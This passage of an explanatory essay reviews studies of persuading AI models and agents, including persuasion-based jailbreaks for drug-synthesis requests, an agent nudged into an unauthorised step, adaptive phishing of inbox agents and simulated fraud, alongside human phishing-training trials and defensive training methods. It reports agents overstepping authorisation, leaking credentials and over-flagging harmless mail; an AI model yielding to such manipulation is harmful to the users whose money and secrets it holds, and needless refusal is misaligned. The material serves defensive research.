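Cialdini is one of the researchers who tried his principles on language models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, used three models that reason in writing before they answer: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In every conversation, someone asked how to make one of six regulated substances, a request the model ought to refuse. For each of the seven principles, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone that left the principle out. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

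The models often gave partial answers, so the researchers had another language model grade each reply as no compliance, partial compliance (some of the chemistry, with key details missing) or full compliance. The headline rates count both partial and full compliance. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that human raters checked 70 of the conversations and largely agreed with the model's grades. Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

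| Principle | Control prompt | Persuasive prompt | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the effect is real and not peculiar to one company's training, but weaker evidence about which principle works best. Compliance with the control prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57%, because each control prompt had to match its persuasive counterpart and some of the settings made the request look more innocent even without the persuasion. Meincke and colleagues also warn against ranking the principles, because the effect of each varied a lot with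 the wording.

The overall compliance rate also depends on which substances the researchers chose. Before the main experiment, they tested many and drew their six from those for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. That was sensible, because persuasion can't raise compliance that is already total and might not shift a firm refusal. But it means the 16-point rise applies to borderline requests.

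The pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), had found a much bigger effect. In 28,000 conversations with an older model, GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from about 33% to 72%. Models may well be getting harder to persuade, but these two experiments can't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer models' reasoning. The pilot used an easier request, in which people asked the model to insult them, and neither experiment ran the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

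Newer models sometimes recognise persuasion tactics. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that "compliance rates plummet" when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make some of their appeals subtler. The 51.3% therefore reflects prompts that the researchers had already adjusted to get past some of the models' suspicion.

These experiments bear only indirectly on whether the flaw is in the agent or in its users, because they test jailbreaking, in which no one turns the model against the person it works for.

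### From forbidden answers to an office inbox

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested that kind of betrayal. An agent is preparing a briefing for a user who has authorised only limited steps. A second agent, which has been helping, asks it to take an unauthorised step, such as releasing the document. Both versions of the test contained the same earlier agreement to cooperate and the same request, but the second agent cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead in only one. Citing it raised the share of cases in which the first agent tried to take the unauthorised step from 43.3% to 96.7%.

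The model in this test, Qwen3-4B, is very small, so we can't infer much from either figure about the agents that companies buy. The more important result is that the first agent still handled the evidence in the briefing correctly. Its only mistake was about what it had permission to do, which a test of factual accuracy would have missed.

Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, used larger models and ordinary workplace email. In their test, an agent working as an inbox assistant receives one email and picks from eight actions, which include reporting it, archiving it, replying, clicking a link and providing information. It can also draft a reply. A program then works out two scores:

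- The detection rate is the share of phishing emails that the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from.
- The compliance rate is the share for which the agent chooses to click a link or provide information, or drafts an unsafe reply.

The agent only states what it would do, and the passwords in the emails are dummies. The detection and compliance scores needn't add up to 100%, because an agent that writes back to ask why the sender needs a password counts as neither detecting the phishing nor complying. An agent that archives the email because it looks dull gets credit for detection, so the detection score is closer to a measure of leaving the email alone than of recognizing the phishing.

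Tan and colleagues first tested six agents on phishing emails from public collections, several of them about twenty years old. All six agents detected every email and complied with none. The researchers then had a language model write new emails and adapted them to each agent in up to 25 rounds, keeping a change only if that agent did worse. They ruled out fake system commands and orders to ignore previous instructions, so the emails had to deceive the agent, much as they would a person.

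| Agent | Detected, before adapting | Detected, after adapting | Complied, before adapting | Complied, after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 92% | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from about a dozen phishing emails, so a single email shifts it by around eight percentage points. The score used to adapt the emails gave more weight to missed detection than to compliance, so emails adapted only for compliance might have produced more of it.

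The researchers then wrote a single set of emails meant to work on any agent and tested it on nine more agents that had not been used in the adaptation. Four of these each detected less than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The worst, Qwen-max, complied with ten of the eleven emails. The other five each detected at least ten of the eleven and complied with one in total.

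Claude Sonnet 5 also detected every email that had been adapted to the other agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash complied with two of the eleven emails adapted to Qwen3.7-Plus. Anthropic's models wrote and revised all the emails, which might have helped Anthropic's agents to recognise them. But GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted them as well, so that can't be the whole explanation.

Tan and colleagues also examined which appeals correlated with failure, using the older list of six principles, which omits unity. Requests that seemed to continue work already under way (commitment) were associated with more failures, while open displays of authority and urgency were associated with fewer. The correlations were weak, at most 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a follow-up on two agents was consistent with them. When the researchers replaced the commitment framing with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4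 and Gemini 3.5 Flash detected every email.

These agents might have classified Dr Smith's call as a textbook scam because it combined a appeal to rank with desperate urgency. The pattern isn't universal, because Radware found that urgency helped its attack on Deep Research in 2025. Perhaps newer agents were trained on many more warnings about urgent emails, or an agent sorting mail is better at detecting phishing than one doing research.

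### Does the same response have the same cause?

Commitment worked well on the chatbots, on Boots's small agent and on the inbox assistants. Meincke and colleagues call such behaviour "parahuman". They suggest that models pick it up from human writing, in which people repeatedly defer to experts and keep their promises. Training on human ratings may then strengthen it, because raters reward answers that seem polite and cooperative. The researchers say they aren't certain. A detail in Dolan's interview fits their account. Telling a model that a survey of people favoured doing something made it more likely to comply, while a survey of AIs had no effect. A system that had learned its habits from human writing would have been trained on many more examples of surveys of people than of surveys of AIs.

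But several causes of the human failures don't apply to models. About half of the nurses who complied had overlooked the dose, and many of Dhamija's participants never looked at the address bar. A model takes in the whole email, including parts a person can't see, and it doesn't have to face an angry doctor if it refuses. Boots therefore uses "authority" and "commitment" as names for kinds of message, without assuming that an agent feels trust or duty.

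People and models might also respond alike because the appeals carry real information. Doctors' orders are usually safe, and a person who mentions an agreement has usually made one. A nurse or a program that learned from experience which requests are honest would give these signs some weight, so some of their persuadability would simply be the use of evidence.

That can't account for Boots's result. The earlier agreement was on record in both versions of the test, so when the second agent mentioned it, the first agent learned nothing new about what its user had allowed. Flattery also gives a model no information about whether a request is legitimate. An agent that gives in to words that carry no information is making a mistake, and correcting it need not remove any useful ability. By contrast, an agent that gives in to a convincing false record is in the same position as the refund clerk.

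The cause also affects which human remedies are worth copying. If talking to colleagues protected the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study, it may have done so because colleagues notice different things. But a second copy of the same model might well fall for the same email as the first.

### What the spread between agents shows

Results on these emails differed sharply, even between products of one company. Of the eleven emails written for any agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 detected all eleven and its GPT-5 mini detected one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differed in the same way. If no useful agent could resist such emails, the agents should all have failed to a similar degree. All of these models read instructions and data as a single stream of text, so that shared design can't explain the gap, and something about their size, age or training must explain it. For this kind of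 deception, the evidence favours the view that training can target persuadability.

Part of the resistance came from general suspicion of emails, including harmless ones. In the same batch, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 each reported five of the nine harmless emails, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported four. Office staff would soon tire of so many false alarms. But on the emails adapted to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected all twelve phishing emails and reported none of the eight harmless ones, so some agents can evidently tell the two apart at least some of the time.

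The agents in these experiments had an easier job than the refund clerk. The phishing emails asked for passwords and other secrets, and the harmless emails never did. An agent could have got a perfect score by following a rule found in many staff handbooks: never send a password by email. No such rule would settle the refund request. The experiments therefore show that training can probably prevent many of the mistakes agents make with email, but they don't test the cases that, in theory, training can't fix.

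Resistance to one kind of persuasion also doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five agents that resisted the phishing emails well. Yet according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, one appeal to unity raised the same model's compliance with a forbidden request from 6% to 66%. In the same piece, Meincke said he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

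Even Claude Sonnet 5's perfect record should be read with some caution. The model faced about 70 phishing emails across the six adapted sets, and 70 without a failure is compatible with a true failure rate of around 4%. At that rate, a company receiving 1,000 such emails a month could expect about 40 to succeed.

The spread also affects who is to blame. A deployer who tested the first six agents on the public collections would have seen no failures and might reasonably have bought the cheapest. The provider is usually better placed to know that a model fails against new attacks, because it can run adaptive tests once for all its customers. If the provider publishes the results and the deployer still connects the weaker model to a mailbox containing secrets, the deployer bears more of the blame.

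### Why click rates and attack success rates don't compare

Comparing the figures side by side does not establish that a bad agent is about as gullible as a student and somewhat less gullible than a nurse.

| Experiment | Who or what faced the deception | What counted as failing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling | 22 nurses, one call each | Setting about giving the drug | 95% |
| Jagatic and colleagues, email from a friend | 487 students, one email each | Giving a password to a fake site | 72% |
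| Meincke and colleagues, persuasive prompts | Three models, 63,000 conversations | Giving at least part of a forbidden method | 51% |
| Tan and colleagues, adapted emails | Qwen3.7-Plus, about a dozen emails | Choosing an unsafe action or drafting an unsafe reply | 83% |

In these experiments, different acts count as failures. Clicking a link is a smaller step than typing a password, and an agent that picks "provide information" from a menu has not yet sent anything.

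The human and model figures also describe different kinds of groups. Jagatic's 72% is the share of students who fell for the email, while the 83% for Qwen3.7-Plus comes from one model that faced about a dozen emails. Running more conversations gives a more precise figure for the model tested but no new information about other models, so for the purpose of generalising, Meincke's 126,000 conversations are a sample of three. Copies of one agent share the same weaknesses, so a company that runs a hundred of them doesn't get the variation it would get from a hundred employees.

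The attackers' effort varied even more. Jagatic's students, for example, did not face attacks that had been rehearsed on them for 25 rounds. Qwen3.7-Plus complied with none of the old phishing emails, 8% of the new ones and 83% of those adapted to it, and any of these figures could be reported as its attack success rate. Human rates also depend on the attackers' effort, as the jump from 16% to 72% shows.

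Studies also differ in who gets counted. A click rate usually counts people who never opened the message as having resisted it, whereas an agent reads everything the experimenter gives it. Hofling's nurses also had no idea that they were in an experiment, but an agent that receives a single email and a menu with an option to report it has a fairly strong hint that it is being tested.

A fair comparison would give staff and agents the same job and the same messages, count only the messages they read, and score the same action, but none of these experiments did that. Comparing results within one experiment is safer because only the appeal changes. A friend's name raised compliance by 56 percentage points among Jagatic's students, and citing an earlier agreement raised it by 53 points for Boots's small agent. The similarity is a coincidence, since a different friend, a different agreement or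 a bigger model would have changed the numbers.

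## Field trials of training staff to resist deception

To find out whether a course makes staff harder to deceive, an employer has to send the same messages to trained and untrained people and compare the results. The early evidence for training rarely came from such a comparison. The large trials that made one have found that training helps a little, makes no difference, or makes things slightly worse.

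### Learning from a mistake

In embedded training, an employer sends its staff a fake phishing email as a test. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the trick and lists the signs they missed. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built an early system, PhishGuru, in the 2000s, which gave its lesson as a one-page comic strip. The researchers reasoned that people ignore ordinary security notices but pay attention just after making a mistake.

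In an early laboratory study, volunteers played an office worker going through an inbox. Some were shown a training comic strip when they clicked a link, and others received the same comic strip as an ordinary email. A week later, 64% of the first group recognised a new phishing email, compared with 7% of the second. Each group had only 14 people, and the researchers left out seven others who never looked at the lesson. *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru et al., 2009) reported that participants in a 515-person trial still remembered their training after 28 days. They had volunteered after the university emailed more than 21,000 people, so they probably cared more about the subject than most staff do.

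A higher detection rate can also come from suspicion alone. In another of the group's tests, 14 people spent 15 minutes reading online guides to phishing. Afterwards they mistook 12% of fake websites for genuine ones, down from 38%, but they also judged 41% of genuine sites to be fake, up from 3%. This is the same trade-off as in the refund example. Embedded training may do better, since CyLab, the university's security research institute, reported in 2009 that the training didn't increase false alarms.

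### Why the untrained group matters

The PhishGuru team also ran a trial at a Portuguese company. Two groups of 100 employees received a fake email, and 42% of one group and 39% of the other clicked and saw a lesson. Two days later they received a different fake email, and 17% and 14% clicked. CyLab presented this drop as evidence that PhishGuru works in the real world.

The trial also had 111 untrained employees who received only the second email, and just 20% of them clicked. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than the lesson. The second email may have been easier to spot, or colleagues on the same floor may have warned one another. The remaining gap of three to six percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

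In *Going Spear Phishing* (2014), Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues sent three fake emails over several months to 1,359 employees of an organisation near Washington, DC. The first, about changes to a timecard, fooled 60% of them, and the second, with a link to a newspaper article, fooled 32%. Among the people who clicked the first time, 34% of those who got the lesson clicked again, compared with 36% of those who were merely told that they had fallen for a test. Without the untrained group, an employer would have concluded that training had nearly halved the share of staff who were fooled. Some staff had suspected that the training page was part of the attack and closed it at once.

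The same mistake is possible with AI agents. A lower attack success rate against a provider's new model is weak evidence that it resists manipulation better, unless the old model faced the same attacks.

### Fifteen months at a large company

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a much larger trial at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, they sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs) in an attached document. The other half saw no such page.

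The half with training took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 in the other half. The difference is smaller as a share of all the emails sent, at about 4.6% against 3.7%. Reading the page was voluntary, so the result is evidence against this way of delivering a lesson, but not necessarily against every lesson.

Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this is only weak evidence.

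Two other measures worked far better. Some participants saw a short warning above each simulated email saying that it looked suspicious. They took 998 dangerous actions, while an equally large group without warnings took 2,994. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion had no statistically significant advantage over the short one. However, the company put these warnings only on its own test emails, so staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real filter would also flag some honest mail.

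The company had also added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% arrived within half an hour. The researchers sent their emails at different times, so they could only estimate how fast staff would catch a mass attack. They calculated that if 100 people received the same email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably come within five minutes. Over the last five months, staff reports identified 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

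The company could handle these reports. About two-thirds were correct, and software sorted out most of the rest, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for a person to examine. Staff didn't tire of reporting over the 15 months. A large group of employees was good at detecting phishing, even though individuals were unreliable at spotting it.

### The lesson or the reminder?

Employees who fail a phishing test and then see a training page receive advice, but they are also reminded that phishing exists and may worry about what their manager will think. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate these effects. They sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and varied what happened after someone entered a password. The table covers employees in four of the groups who failed at least once.

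| What followed a failed test | People who failed | Entered a password on two emails | Entered a password on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| A lesson at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| A lesson the next morning, compulsory within a week | 146 | 13.7% | 0% |
| An email threatening compulsory training | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

All three measures worked better than doing nothing. But people who got the threatening email, which contained no advice on how to recognise phishing, clicked on fewer links afterwards than people who got the immediate lesson. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder and that its content adds little.

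The threat was more than a reminder, because the company copied in the employee's manager. Caputo and colleagues came closer to testing a reminder alone. In their trial, untrained staff got only a notice that they had clicked on a phishing email, and they did about as well as staff who got a lesson.

Interviews with 25 of the Swiss employees suggest why. Most had closed the training page as soon as they realised it was a test. The few who read it said they already knew the rules, although they had fallen for all three emails. They blamed the number of messages they had to get through, and one said of clicking on links, "That's just my way of working." If the problem is inattention, explaining again what a suspicious address looks like won't solve it. Compulsory training didn't help the people who had failed twice either, although there were few of them.

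### Ten emails to hospital staff

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial so far. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, people who clicked on a link saw a lesson, and each group had a different kind. The lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just received. In the fifth group, those who clicked saw an error page.

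On average, the failure rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. An email about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. The table compares the trained and untrained groups on five of the emails.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, range of the four trained groups |
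|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by about two-thirds but barely changed clicks on the vacation email. Training may teach people to spot crude lies but not plausible ones, although the Outlook password email, which was also easy to spot, doesn't fit this pattern.

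The hospital also required a yearly security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken it and whether they fell for a simulated email. Staff who had taken it within the past month did no better than those who were more than a year out of date.

More than half of the sessions with the embedded lessons ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. This fits Herley's argument that ignoring security advice is often rational.

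The most hopeful finding is that the few people who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who received one but didn't finish it. They may have learned something from the lesson, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish lessons and to read their email carefully. Ho and colleagues see some evidence for the first explanation, because people who finished a static page showed no such benefit. But finishing a static page only required clicking a button at the bottom, while finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, so the people who did so may simply have been more conscientious. Only a trial that gets a random half of the staff to finish the lesson could settle this.

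*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) came closer to that. It covered 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, most of whom completed a compulsory course before receiving a simulated phishing email. One group watched videos and took a quiz, while another also did interactive exercises. Neither course had a significant effect on clicks or reports. The difficulty of the email again mattered more: 7% clicked on the easy ones and 15% on the hard ones. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could have missed a small benefit from training. But the two trained groups had about 6,000 people each, so the exercises probably added little to the videos.

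### Strangers at the door and on the telephone

All these trials measured reactions to emails sent to many people. The company in the 15-month trial also planned to test "CEO fraud", in which the attacker poses as a chief executive, but cancelled that email because it caused too much confusion. The closest evidence on pretexting comes from three smaller Dutch experiments.

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015), in *The Persuasion and Security Awareness Experiment*, sent people to the offices of 118 university employees to ask for their office keys. Of the employees who had received no training, 62.5% handed them over, compared with 37% of those who had first received information about social engineering. The effect was much larger than in any of the email trials, perhaps because the information dealt with a single, unusual request that staff could easily recognise.

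The benefit of training may not last. In *Telephone-Based Social Engineering Attacks* (2016), Bullée and colleagues had callers tell 48 employees that their computers were sending spam and that they should download a program to fix it. Without training, 46% did so, compared with 9% of those who had received information about such scams a week earlier and 55% of those who had received it two weeks earlier. The groups were too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but one would expect the benefit of a reminder to fade within weeks. Fading might also explain some of the disagreement between the email trials, since Lain and colleagues point out that the trials that found no improvement had sent their emails further apart.

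Even a warning just before the request may fail. Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and Warnings Are Not Effective to Prevent Social Engineering Attacks*, asked 278 people in a Dutch shopping district to fill in a questionnaire that requested personal details. About 79% gave their email address and about 44% gave some of their bank account number. Warning people beforehand not to share such details didn't reduce these rates. The participants were shoppers, not staff, and they may not have thought the warning applied to a friendly researcher with a clipboard. In the company trial, the warnings were attached to the suspicious email itself, so it was clearer what they referred to.

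### What defenders of training can say

These trials may understate the value of training because they didn't compare trained people with people who knew nothing about phishing. UC San Diego Health put everyone through a yearly course, and the Swiss company had been running phishing tests for years. The trials measured the effect of further training, and earlier training may have helped more. Embedded training also reaches only people who fail a test, so the hospital's average effect of 1.7 percentage points includes many who had never seen an embedded lesson. The effect on those who had may have been larger.

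They can also argue that the lessons were poor or that nobody read them. Ho and colleagues accept that a different kind of training, such as live sessions with an instructor who explains each person's mistake, might do much better. But such sessions would cost far more, and nobody has shown that they work at this scale. The researchers would rather spend the money on technical measures. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* lists two-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

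A better defence of training is that clicks are the wrong measure. An attacker needs only one person to click, so reducing the click rate from 10% to 8% hardly matters in a company of thousands. On this view, training should teach people to report suspicious messages, including the ones they have already fallen for, because a single report is enough to alert the company.

The trials support the value of reporting but not the claim that training increases it. In Rozema and Davis's trial, someone reported between 36% and 55% of the simulated emails before anyone clicked on them, depending on the training group, and training made no significant difference. In the 15-month trial, people reported more when the company told them that they had correctly identified a phishing email. In the six-week trial, the Swiss company offered each successful reporter a box of chocolates, but this had no measurable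 effect, and one employee said that people shouldn't need rewards for doing the right thing.

An alarm of this kind also depends on the attacker sending the same message to many people. It offers little protection to a payments clerk who gets a single phone call from someone claiming to be the finance director.

Lain and colleagues suggest replacing surprise tests with announced drills, a change similar to the one fire drills went through. Staff would receive an email labelled as a test and practise reporting it. This would still remind them of the threat without tricking them, but the researchers didn't test the idea in their trial.

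### Is a click a personal failing?

To some extent, the same people fall for phishing repeatedly while the rest stay safe, as we would expect if falling for it were mainly a fault of character. Caputo and colleagues found that many people clicked on either all three emails or none, and one employee in the hospital trial failed every test.

Most failures were spread across the staff rather than concentrated in a few people who failed repeatedly. Over eight months, 56% of the hospital's staff clicked at least once, and 10% did so three times or more. If everyone had had the same chance of about 12% of failing each test, roughly 64% would have failed at least once and 6% three times or more. The real figures show that some people are more easily fooled than others, but they are not far from what chance alone would produce. The 3.5% of staff who failed four or more tests accounted for only about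 one click in six, so dismissing all of them would leave most of the problem in place.

Resisting one email is also a weak predictor of resisting the next. Of the people who did not click on the first email from Caputo and colleagues, 28% clicked on the second, compared with about 34% of those who had clicked on the first.

Risk also varied by job. In the 15-month trial, staff who spent the day using one specialised program, such as shop workers at a till, were most at risk. They failed more often than people who rarely used a computer.

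An employer therefore has weak grounds for treating a single click as proof of carelessness. The same workforce failed 2% of the time with one message and 31% with another, and a one-line warning cut dangerous actions by two-thirds. Attackers choose the message, and the employer decides whether staff have a warning, a report button and enough time to read email properly. Reprimands, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises against, could also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes, and those reports are among the most useful a company can get. Among people in the 15-month trial who took a dangerous action and had not been told about the test, 6% reported the email immediately afterwards.

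This doesn't excuse every employee who failed. One of the Swiss employees was certain that two of the emails were bad but opened them anyway. Someone who ignores a clear rule, or recognizes a deception and goes ahead, has made a choice that an overloaded colleague has not. The trials counted both as failures, so an employer can't distinguish them by click rate.

Divided attention is also a much weaker excuse for an AI agent than for staff. When staff training fails because nobody reads it, that is no reason to expect the training of models to fail. But if a model keeps falling for a trick that its training covered, the provider can't as easily blame inattention.

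## Attempts to train models to resist manipulation

Ho and colleagues found that staff often close a training page within seconds. A model cannot skip its training, because the provider directly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Most of the methods described here use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the provider adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Deciding what to score is hard, because a model that earns points only for turning attackers away can get full marks by turning everyone away.

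### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to prioritise instructions by source. The provider's rules rank highest, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user, and finally those in content a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the models learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted, including requests for an unrelated task.

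An agent trained this way can still follow an emailed instruction to enter a website's login code, because its user wants to log in. But if the user has asked for a summary of the day's mail, the agent should ignore an instruction to send an employee's address to an unknown server, because that isn't part of the task.

Such training easily goes wrong. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, point out that a model may break the ranking only because it could not do the task, and that it may learn to refuse too much. They built training tasks whose answers a program can check, and generated new attacks during training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* uses even simpler tasks. Two parties ask for different changes to the same text (one might want capitals and the other lower case), and short programs produce both results. The training teaches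 the model to prefer the one that the higher-ranked party wanted.

After training on IH-Challenge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini respected the ranking 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%, so its failures fell by almost two-thirds. Unsafe behaviour dropped from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also became more helpful on general safety tests, which suggests it hadn't simply learned to refuse. It got the maximum score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker can write new ones.

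The ranking also leaves the agent to judge whether a request is compatible with what its user wants, and a liar can influence that judgement. The human-resources email that fooled Deep Research presented its demand as part of the "new employee process" the user had asked about. Hofling's nurses had a ranking as well, since hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, but a confident doctor with a plausible story got them to put his order above the rules.

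### An attacker that learns

To train against attacks, a provider first needs attacks that work. OpenAI found them for its Atlas browser by training the attacking model with reinforcement learning too, so that it learned from which of its own attempts had succeeded. The company wanted attacks that lead an agent through a long series of harmful steps, which people testing by hand rarely find. The trained attacker could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not.

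OpenAI can see the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over criminals. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring and instructions around the model, and it can copy methods it sees criminals using.

The method resembles embedded training because the correction addresses the message that caused the mistake. But the company in the 15-month trial sent each participant only eight simulated emails, while an automated attacker can keep generating new attacks for as long as the provider pays for the computing.

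OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a successor that the company trained through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used tests.

The defender still learns only from the attacks the attacker finds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that adaptive attacks defeated many published defences. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the attackers knew about the defence and had a chance to work around it.

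### Learning when to give in

An agent that learns only from attacks may become stubborn. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to avoid this by including good arguments in the training. They had models discuss questions with known answers and branched each conversation to see where different replies led. The training then favoured replies in which a model changed its wrong answer when its partner was right and kept its right answer when its partner was wrong.

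Models trained only to resist manipulation became worse at accepting corrections, and those trained only to accept corrections became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall results. This combined training also helped when a stronger and a weaker model worked as a pair. Without it, the pair's result depended on which model spoke first.

In the refund example, training only to resist corresponds to the stricter rule, and balanced training aims for something better. But a refund differs from a trivia question, whose answer the trainer can look up and the model may already partly know. Training can't teach the model whether a department head approved a particular refund, so the agent has to learn to check.

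### A fraudster who keeps talking

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested whether agents do check. They built more than 30 simulated apps for tasks such as shopping, travel and payments, and had an agent use them on behalf of an invented user. GPT-5.4 played the fraudster and could reach the agent only through messages. The researchers planned the frauds with advice from anti-fraud specialists. In one plan, the fraudster first asks for $50 for parking and works up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. If the agent refuses, the fraudster changes tactics, for example from urgency to an emotional appeal. The attack succeeds if the agent transfers money without authority or gives away login details.

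Half of the 320 tasks are in Chinese and half are in English. All eleven models failed some of the Chinese ones. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6, at 16.9%, and most often against Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, at 84.3%. On average, GPT-6 lost ¥67 of its user's money per task and Qwen3-8B lost ¥3,536.

The ten models that also took the English tasks failed between 38.8% and 94.4% of them. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 18.1% in Chinese to 43.1% in English, while Gemini 3.1's fell from 52.5% to 38.8%. He and colleagues conclude that resistance depends on language and culture. But they wrote the two sets of tasks separately, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Either way, a company's test results in one language may not hold for offices that work in another.

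The agents had tools for checking what the fraudster told them, such as a list of contacts they could call, but they rarely used them. On the Chinese tasks, they checked an average of 14.5% of the claims that needed checking. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 31.6%, but still fell for 75% of the attacks. GPT-6 checked only 13.8%, so its better result seems to come from general caution.

The tasks have four levels of difficulty. At the two easier levels, the fraudster knows little about the user, and relatives will truthfully deny the story if the agent calls them. At the third level, the fraudster knows a great deal, including the user's past transactions, and nobody is available to confirm or deny the story. At the fourth, accomplices have taken over the channels the agent would use to check the story, and they confirm it.

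The fraud succeeded much more often at the third level, which He and colleagues attribute to agents no longer being able to check the fraudster's claims. That would fit the theoretical argument that resistance depends on what an agent can verify. But the fraudster also knew much more at that level, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. At the fourth level, some agents sensibly called a relative to check the story, but the person they reached was an accomplice who confirmed it, so they went ahead with more confidence.

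### Training against the fraudster

He and colleagues used the same simulated apps to train Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the eleven. Their method, META-SEA, works in rounds:

1. An attacking model designs a fraud and tries it on the agent.
2. The attacker studies the record of what happened, then revises the fraud and its notes on what works. Its own weights stay fixed.
3. The agent earns points at each turn for checking a claim or holding out under pressure, and loses points for dangerous actions such as transferring money.
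4. At the end of the conversation, the agent gains 1 point if the attack failed and loses 0.5 if it succeeded. The training then adjusts its weights.

The researchers used the 320 human-written tasks only for testing. On the Chinese tasks, the success rate of attacks on the model fell from 84.3% to 38.8% after training, and its average loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥562. The share of claims it checked rose from 9.9% to 24.7%.

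Simpler methods helped the same model less. The best safety instructions that another language model could write for it lowered the rate only to 73.8%. Ordinary training on examples of the model's own good moves lowered it to 56.3%.

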